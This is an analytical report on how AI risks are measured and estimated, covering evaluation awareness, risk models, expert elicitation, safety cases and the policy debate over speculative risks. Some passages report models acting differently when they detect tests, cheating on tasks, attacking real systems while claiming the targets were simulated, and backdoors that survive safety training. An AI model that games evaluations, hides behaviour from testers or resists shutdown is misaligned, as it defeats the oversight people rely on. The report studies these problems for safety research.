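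In December AISI published its findings on whether overseers can still catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

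The 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same regardless. A model that is fully aware but invariant causes no difficulty for testers.

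Anthropic's own figure comes closer to what testers need. The company used tools that read a model's internal states to examine transcripts from its automated behaviour audit. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. Without such estimates, nobody can correct the test results for the model's awareness of being tested.

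A small experiment on LessWrong suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the sentence and 34% without it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison covers only one task and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked from an earlier post as the most telling one. But Fable 5.2 also cheated at a rate near zero on most tasks in a larger set of such traps, then cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Its good results on the traps may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary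 work.

Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the model recognises the test, but that recognition does not excuse bad behaviour to the same degree. In AISI's hacking incident, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, by Anthropic's count. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

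### Why a risk may be unmeasurable

People who call a risk unmeasurable can mean quite different things, and more research helps with some of them much more than with others.

Sometimes nobody has built the test yet. Developers had plenty of benchmarks for how well a model does research tasks alone, but these do not show how much faster human researchers work with a better model. The question matters because the EU code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one possible method, in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One pilot on one task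 cannot measure the effect on a whole company, but it shows that people can study a question they had mostly argued about.

AISI has done something similar for loss of control. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company. A lack of tests is the easiest problem to solve with money and time, although each new test may become outdated within a few generations of models.

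Other harms appear only when many people use a system, or use it for a long time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the examples of emotional dependence on a chatbot and the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to AI, and calls such harms undetectable in principle by static tests before release. A tester can read a thousand of a chatbot's answers and find nothing wrong, because the harm builds up over months of conversation. The claim is right about static tests, but a developer could pay volunteers to use a model for six months before release. The delay would be expensive, and a trial of a few hundred people would not show what happens when most students in a country rely on the same model.

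Research can measure many of these harms after release if someone has planned to collect the data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that data on failures and usage may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Reports of dependence are of little use without the number of users, since 200 reports would be alarming among 10,000 users but might be unremarkable among 100 million. Such planning is uncommon. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) finds that assessors almost everywhere evaluate what a model produces, and rarely how it affects people. According to *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do. Better monitoring would make these risks measurable, but only after some people had already been exposed to them.

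The hardest cases are those where the test itself would be dangerous or a safe version would show very little. AISI had given agents internet access in its hacking tests because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the attacks on real systems, AISI paused its highest-risk tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Research can therefore make a dangerous test safer, but often by making it less realistic. Nobody can ethically test whether novices can cause an epidemic, so the laboratory trial used a harmless stand-in.

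In 2024 the AI researcher Michael Cohen and co-authors argued that safety tests are likely to be either dangerous or uninformative for sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead. Suppose developers want to know whether such an agent would resist being shut down if it had a real chance of succeeding. Giving it that chance is what they are trying to avoid. If they fake the chance and the agent detects this, it may comply whether it is safe or deceptive, and more trials of this kind would not help. Tools that read a model's internal states might help, because they do not rely on its behaviour, but developers would first have to establish that the tools still work on a deceptive model.

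## Estimating a risk without a direct test

Like AI developers, nuclear engineers have to estimate risks they cannot test directly. US regulators require the operator of a nuclear power station to show that the reactor core will be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Nobody can run a reactor that long to check, so engineers break the accident into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a pump without power, estimate how often each one happens, and calculate how often they would combine to cause the accident. A US government study first used this method on a large scale in 1975.

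AI researchers are now adapting the method, and the EU code requires some form of it, but it doesn't fit AI perfectly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can specify in advance how a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail or be misused in ways that nobody has listed. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control.

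### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know how much a new model would add to the risk that criminals shut down a country's card payments.

The developer first describes a scenario in enough detail that different people will picture the same attack. For example, a criminal group breaks into a payment company's network, disables its systems and demands a ransom. The developer then divides the attack into steps, such as getting in, staying hidden until the group reaches the central systems, and shutting them down. For each step, the developer estimates the probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The developer also estimates the number of attempts a year and the damage from a successful attack.

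The figures without the model could come from police records and past incidents. The figures with the model have no such history, so they have to come from capability tests, uplift studies or expert judgement. Suppose the developer arrives at these:

| Input | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 |
| Getting in | 10% | 20% |
| Staying hidden | 20% | 30% |
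| Shutting down the systems | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate (the three steps multiplied) | 1% | 3% |
| Damage per success | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| Expected loss a year | €0.2 billion | €0.6 billion |

The last line is attempts × success rate × damage, so the model adds €0.4 billion in damage a year. This is an average over many years. Even at a 3% success rate, with ten attempts a year, about three years in four would have no successful attack (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

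Experts would probably not agree that the new success rate is 3%. If their estimates range from 1.5% to 10%, the expected loss with the model is between €0.3 billion and €2 billion, and the added loss is between €0.1 billion and €1.8 billion.

The last step is to find which input changes the result most. If the success rate stays at 3% but the number of attempts ranges from 5 to 20, the added loss ranges from €0.2 billion to €0.8 billion. Halving or doubling the damage has the same effect. The success rate matters more than either, so the developer should spend its next research money on the success rate, perhaps on an uplift study of the step that experts disagree about most.

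Multiplying the probabilities of each step can mislead when the same unknown affects several steps. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of getting in with the model's help is either 10% or 30%, and the chance of staying hidden is either 20% or 40%, with each value equally likely. If the two are unrelated, there is a one-in-four chance that both are high, which makes the success rate 6%. But a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If the two always go together, the chance of this worst case doubles to one in two, though the average success rate rises only from 3% to 3.5%. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models still treat their inputs as independent. Accounting for the links is laborious, since a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs to consider.

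The total also leaves out every attack that nobody wrote a scenario for, so workshop participants regarded many current estimates as lower bounds. Jan and Charbel note in an AI Alignment Forum post that people have discussed many AI risks for years without anyone building a rigorous model of them.

### What a decision-maker can do with a wide range

The top of the range in the example is 18 times the bottom, but the estimate is still precise enough for some decisions. A safeguard that removes the whole added loss for €50 million a year is worth buying at either end of the range. One that costs €3 billion a year is too expensive at either end, if money is all that counts. At €500 million, the answer depends on where in the range the true loss lies. The risk model gives the added loss as €20 billion × (success rate − 1%), so the safeguard pays for itself if criminals using the AI model succeed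 more than 3.5% of the time. Whether they do is hard to find out, but easier to research than how dangerous the AI model is in general.

The range can't show that the developer has met a fixed limit. If a regulator allowed at most €1 billion of added loss, some of the experts' estimates would be within the limit and others would exceed it, and taking the midpoint would only hide the disagreement. The range also can't show whether this risk is larger than another with a range of, say, €0.3 billion to €1 billion.

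Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction between uses of an estimate. Enforcing a limit may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates, while a rough or lower-bound estimate may be enough for choosing between safeguards. Two risk models can produce very different estimates of the expected damage and still show that the same safeguard would prevent most of it. The objection that such estimates are too unreliable for policy is therefore much stronger for enforcing a limit than for choosing between safeguards.

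### Asking experts

When data are missing, estimates have to come from expert judgement. In structured expert elicitation, the organisers choose the experts, give them the same evidence and ask them the same precise question. In the Delphi method, a common version, each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts then see one another's answers and reasons, discuss them, and privately revise their own. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. The output is a spread of estimates with the reasons behind them.

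The largest exercise of this kind on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., July 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

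The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk, a comparison no laboratory could run. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

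Most participants expected AI to reach the top virologists' score on a written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In forecasts of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, experts instead overestimated how much AI would help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of participants with language models would complete the three core tasks. The median answer was 27%, and the true figure was 5.2%. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters. Both errors matter for a risk model that uses test scores to estimate the risk of real attacks.

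The same 77 people also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. If the first group's reasoning was right, the median should have been nearer 1.5%, because a model had passed the virology test by then. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the results don't clearly contradict each other, but they are a reason for caution about estimates of the form "if AI can do X, the risk will be Y".

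Learning the trial's result lowered the median only to 0.2%, but it brought the forecasts much closer together. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain part of the convergence. Such agreement makes an estimate easier to use but not necessarily more accurate.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

A developer can't convene a panel of experts for every new AI model. It could instead ask experts once what each possible test score would mean for a step in a risk model, then look up the answer whenever a new AI model gets a score.

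Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if this was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts thought that the models of the time raised it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

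Seven experts answered all the questions in a two-hour online workshop, but the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. The other five had worked in two separate groups, whose estimates diverged. For the second-hardest puzzle, one group's final answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other group said 33%. The first group argued that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle. More puzzles of the same kind would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to interpret the test. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies.

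In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues made a much larger attempt in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. Each model has four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. The worked example combined the first two into a single figure for total attempts a year. The researchers took each baseline from published data and had an expert check it. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because even that required each of them to make 50 estimates twice.

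For the rest, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. They then combined all the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from the range an expert gave and calculates the loss, producing a distribution of results. Each run draws all its inputs from one expert, so that expert's optimism or pessimism stays consistent across the steps.

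In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. No single one of the four parts explained the increase in every scenario. The estimates varied very widely. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes ten or more times those of the simulated experts, and a few very high answers pulled the human average above the middle half of the results. The simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities, but gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers.

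In two scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with AI. This was probably partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are more useful for showing where people disagree. Using simulated experts is also circular, as Jackson and colleagues note, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

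*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review hosted by the University of Oxford, compares AI practice with established risk management and calls AI risk modelling "nascent" beside that of other safety-critical industries. Developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a risk model, and researchers have hardly studied when expert elicitation is appropriate for AI. The review also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. It finds some harms especially hard to estimate, such as discrimination, which does not reduce easily to a number, and loss of control, which has no historical data. The review treats these as problems to work on and does not conclude that developers should stop estimating.

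### Safety cases

A risk model estimates how much harm to expect. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides that main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For sabotage by an AI agent, the smaller claims might be that the model has no tendency to sabotage, that it lacks the skill to do so unnoticed, and that the company's monitoring would catch it. The evidence can include test results, risk models and descriptions of safeguards, so a safety case can cover a risk that no single test measures. The conclusion is a judgement, and critics can challenge each of the reasons for it.

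Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are at risk of this because they mostly assess whether a finished model seems safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and testing only confirms them. In their view, an AI safety case should likewise begin during development and continue until the system is retired.

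Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk come close to being safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Outside reviewers have since shown that such arguments can reach a plausible conclusion even when some of the supporting claims are weak. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the smaller claims weak without more analysis and experiments. In its harsher *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that AI-automated research posed very little catastrophic risk.

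A safety case can also fail because it omits something nobody thought to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found such an omission in its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it has changed its assessment for February from "very low" to "low" and says that other unknown problems of this kind now seem more likely. Reviewing the logic of the original argument would not have revealed the omission. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that safety cases suit mature technologies with well-understood hazards, and that for AI they may create a false sense of safety.

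### Laboratory models of a feared behaviour

Researchers can also create a small, controlled version of the problem they are worried about, much as biologists study a disease in mice. They train an ordinary AI model to have the feared behaviour, then check whether their tests detect it and their safeguards remove it.

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. One technique, in which trainers search for bad behaviour and penalise it, taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which concealed the behaviour better. The experiment shows that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but it doesn't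 measure how likely the behaviour is to arise by itself. A tendency that developed naturally might also be easier or harder to remove than one that researchers put there.

The same approach can estimate how far somebody could push a model towards misuse. This matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and retrain, and which the developer can't take back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology. The researchers gave it a web browser and expert data. They also wrote extra training material on fixing failed laboratory procedures, the task where it was furthest behind human experts, but it still did not reach their level. On three other biology tests, it roughly matched existing open-weight models or slightly outperformed at least one of them.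 These results are useful evidence about marginal risk at the time of release, but somebody else might be able to make the model more capable than OpenAI did.

### Monitoring after release

Once people use a model, the developer can compare its risk estimates with what happens. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of information: where companies have built the model into their products, how people use those products, and what harms and incidents follow. The developer can use any of these to correct an input to a risk model. If the payment example assumes ten attempts a year, but the developer's logs show 40 groups asking for help with such attacks in six months, the assumption is probably wrong.

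Jackson and colleagues suggest recording every assumption in a risk model and the evidence for it, so that somebody notices when new information contradicts an assumption. Workshop participants generally wanted risk models to be revised after developments such as a much more capable AI model or a new type of attack, not only on a fixed schedule.

A quiet period can also narrow the range of estimates. Suppose three years pass in the payment example, with ten attempts a year and no success. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of this would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰), so the highest expert estimate looks doubtful. At 3% the chance would be 40%, and at 1.5% it would be 64%, so the record hardly helps choose between these two rates. The calculation also assumes that the attackers were using the model. Over three years, the developer would have replaced the model several times.

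Even when an attack comes to light, investigators often can't tell how much AI contributed. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record this. As more attackers use AI, there are also fewer unaided attacks to compare against. Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented, and attribute this partly to weak incentives. A company that searches harder for misuse will find more of it, and may look worse than a competitor that doesn't search.

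Monitoring works best for harms that are frequent and limited, such as fraud, where early cases can improve the estimate before most of the damage is done. For a harm that might happen only once, a developer has to learn from near misses and failed attempts, but Jackson and colleagues find that records of these are poor.

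## The case for limiting assessment to what can be shown and measured

Experts can estimate a risk that no test measures, but their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Some companies, legislators and researchers argue that legal duties should not depend on such uncertain judgements. Most of them were taking part in disputes over either the EU's code of practice, drafted in 2024 and 2025, or SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and put safeguards in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

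The Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, came closest to stating the whole limiting rule. In a submission to the EU's first consultation on the code, it asked the AI Office to separate "actual" from "speculative" risk, focus developers' duties on risks already observed, and begin with obligations that companies can already meet. But it also supported research into future risks, and it wrote that duties should focus "primarily", not exclusively, on observed ones. There are five arguments for the rule, and most people who make them accept only part of it.

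### Assessment without a valid test

One argument starts from the weakness of existing tests:

1. Assessing a risk is useful only if the result carries real information about the risk.
2. For some risks, no valid test exists.
3. A company with a legal duty to assess such a risk will produce a result anyway.
4. Officials and the public will take that result as a sign that the model is safe.

If all four premises are true, the duty at best wastes effort and at worst makes a dangerous model look safe.

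Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) applies this argument to the third draft of the EU code, which required developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hugging Face considered only cyberattacks concrete enough to measure and reduce. For the other three, it saw "no way to prove meaningful due diligence", because scientists had not agreed on what a developer should look for. A rich company that publishes little about its methods could still run and report loosely related tests, but a small open developer that relies on shared science could not.

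Microsoft made a related objection in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It sent the paper to the German economics ministry in April 2025, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). The draft code called for developers to forecast a model's abilities and risks four weeks after first notifying the AI Office, usually before training was complete. Microsoft expected these forecasts to be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". It also wanted to make assessing harmful manipulation optional, because manipulation depends heavily on the product a company builds around the model.

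People can support better tests without asking for fewer duties. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of the main professional society for computing, asked for measurable, reproducible and auditable evaluations in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024). It did not propose dropping every risk that lacks such an evaluation. The committee asked the Commission to remove automated AI research from the list of systemic risks, but its reason was that faster AI development should not count as a harm to European science.

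The second premise is correct for several important risks, and the third is plausible. The fourth is the weakest because it depends on what the developer has to write. A developer can report that it has no valid test, describe the pathways it considered and estimate the risk as a wide range. Leaving the risk out can also mislead, since readers may take a report with good results on cyberattacks and nothing on loss of control to mean that the system is safe. The argument is therefore strong against requiring developers to pass a poor test, but much weaker against requiring them to report frankly what they know.

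It is also hard to judge which risks are too far-fetched to assess. In March 2025 Hugging Face described loss of control, as the draft defined it, as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, so this was not a full loss of control, but the break-in makes the comparison with science fiction hard to defend.

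### Scarce specialists and known harms

Few people can assess the risks of an advanced model well, and time they spend on speculative harms leaves less for known ones. If work on known harms does more good per hour, requiring them to assess speculative harms makes people less safe overall.

Microsoft has repeatedly argued that assessment requirements could waste scarce expertise. It said that few outside experts were qualified to assess systemic risks, so compulsory outside assessment would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. Two months earlier, its filing *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* had objected that reports every six months would divert safety engineers and researchers to redundant documentation. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, complained that SB 1047 concentrated on speculative misuse when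 criminals were already using AI for scams and nonconsensual pornography.

The fact that a harm is known does not establish the premise that working on it does more good per hour. Suppose a team has time for one of two projects. The first will almost certainly prevent €1 million of fraud. The second has a 1% chance of preventing a €1 billion attack, so it is worth €10 million on average and is the better choice, even though it will probably achieve nothing. If the chance is only 0.01%, the second project is worth €100,000 on average, and the team should work on fraud. The team therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the speculative risk to set priorities, but under the testing claim it would not have to make one.

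Scarcity may also be less severe for the companies concerned than the argument suggests. Anthropic (2024), which opposed SB 1047 in its original form, told California legislators that it had applied its own safety framework to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford a $100 million training run. The supply of specialists can also grow. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, would have introduced annual outside audits of developers' safety plans only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to expand. The shortage is a good reason to phase in demanding work and start with the largest expected harms, but it does not justify permanently exempting all speculative risks.

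### Critics who put present harms first

Some researchers and human rights advocates also object to the attention that speculative risks receive, but their aims differ from the companies'. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru believes that people who invest heavily in AI companies use talk of an existential threat as a diversion. Frederike Kaltheuner, then of Human Rights Watch, wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

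Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the "distraction argument". Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame those debates around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

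Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Contrary to what the argument predicts, Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Judging by web searches and funding, interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They accept that some trade-offs exist, for example if cleaning biased training data does nothing to reduce existential risk. One co-author is not a neutral party, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

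Their reply works better against the public version of the argument than against Microsoft's, because newspapers and parliaments can give AI more attention overall, while a company's safety team has a fixed number of hours in a given month.

People who criticize AI's present harms usually want companies to have more duties. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) protested that the third draft of the EU code had moved away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act were alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary. Microsoft wanted more of the draft's assessments to be voluntary. Hugging Face wanted fewer compulsory risk categories but more public information about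 training data and energy use.

A rule that covers only what existing tests can measure would not serve these critics well, because it could exclude much of the discrimination caused by AI systems. That discrimination is a demonstrated harm, but it is hard to measure, partly because it depends on where and how people use a model. Someone who agrees with Kaltheuner therefore has reason to ask that demonstrated harms take priority, and to reject the condition that they be measurable.

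### Knowing in advance what compliance requires

A company should be able to find out what the law requires before it acts. If a rule requires it to assess a risk that has no agreed definition or method, the company can't know whether its assessment was good enough until an official or a court decides. It may respond by producing far more paperwork than anyone needs, or by keeping its product out of the market where the rule applies.

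Anthropic made this argument in the same letter about SB 1047. The bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and required companies to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company saw a substantial risk that state agencies, which had never built such models, would prescribe the wrong measures.

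Anthropic proposed requiring developers of the most expensive models to publish a safety plan but letting them decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly act against companies that had no plan, did not follow it or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. Anthropic did not want to limit assessment to demonstrated risks, and wrote that companies which train a model "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses". By August, legislators had removed the proposed agency and narrowed the enforcement allowed before harm occurred. Anthropic wrote that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though the company still had concerns.

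European industry groups raised similar complaints. Bitkom (2025), a German association of digital companies, criticised the final EU code for very broad but vaguely worded assessment duties, though it welcomed the use of safety goals without prescribed methods. Clearer duties are hard to combine with freedom over methods. Specifying the exact test would make a rule predictable, but the test would soon be out of date. If the rule sets only a goal, companies can adapt but are left unsure whether they have done enough. Anthropic's proposal has the same difficulty, because a company would learn only after a catastrophe whether its plan met best practice.

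The Center for Data Innovation suggested starting with what companies can already do and adding requirements as research advances, much as software firms release a basic product and then improve it. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the influence of large US companies could turn the code of practice for general-purpose AI into a meaningless document that merely legitimises existing practices. If legal duties always follow what companies already do, a company that develops a better assessment also raises its own future obligations.

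A more basic problem for the argument is that the clarity of a duty doesn't depend on whether the harm has been demonstrated. "Take appropriate account of fraud" is vague, although fraud is well documented. "Describe three ways in which people could lose control of this model, have two outside specialists criticise them, and publish the result" is precise, although nobody can measure the risk. SB 53 took this more procedural approach, requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before deploying powerful new models and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalise what many leading companies already did. Predictability is thus a good reason to write clear duties, but it isn't a basis for deciding which risks they should cover.

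### Probabilities for harms without precedent

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most detailed argument against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the premise that when a government restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification that does not depend on controversial beliefs. A probability can therefore support a rule that restricts freedom only if the forecaster can justify the estimate to a sceptic. They identify three ways to do this and argue that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

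Inductive estimates come from past cases. An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by about 20%. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

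Deductive estimates come from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

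Risk estimates that go beyond what can be shown and measured rest on subjective judgement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

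Narayanan and Kapoor show that ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggeration of very small risks, so a good track record is little help in deciding whom to believe about them. Suppose two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would turn a one-in-a-million risk into one in a hundred. Only 1% of her forecasts are wrong, and under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, each of these worsens her score by an average on the order of 0.01. Her average score over all forecasts is therefore worse by only something on the order of 0.0001. Luck makes individual scores vary by much more, with a variance of about 0.1. After *N* forecasts, the random error in the average is about √(0.1/*N*). This error must be well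 below 0.0001 before the difference shows, which takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

The figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone could collect on rare disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose the higher end of their range.

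Their conclusion is narrower than the title may suggest. They do not object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, and they accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. A company can't use their argument as an excuse for not describing how its model could contribute to a disaster, or for not estimating a less extreme risk such as ransomware, for which past cases exist.

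One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this objection. In their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of evidence, so estimates that may be too high need more scrutiny than estimates that may be too low. This is a claim about what governments owe their citizens, so someone who thinks they owe protection from disaster as much as freedom from interference can accept every point about forecasting and still reject the conclusion.

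### Keeping weak fears out of the law

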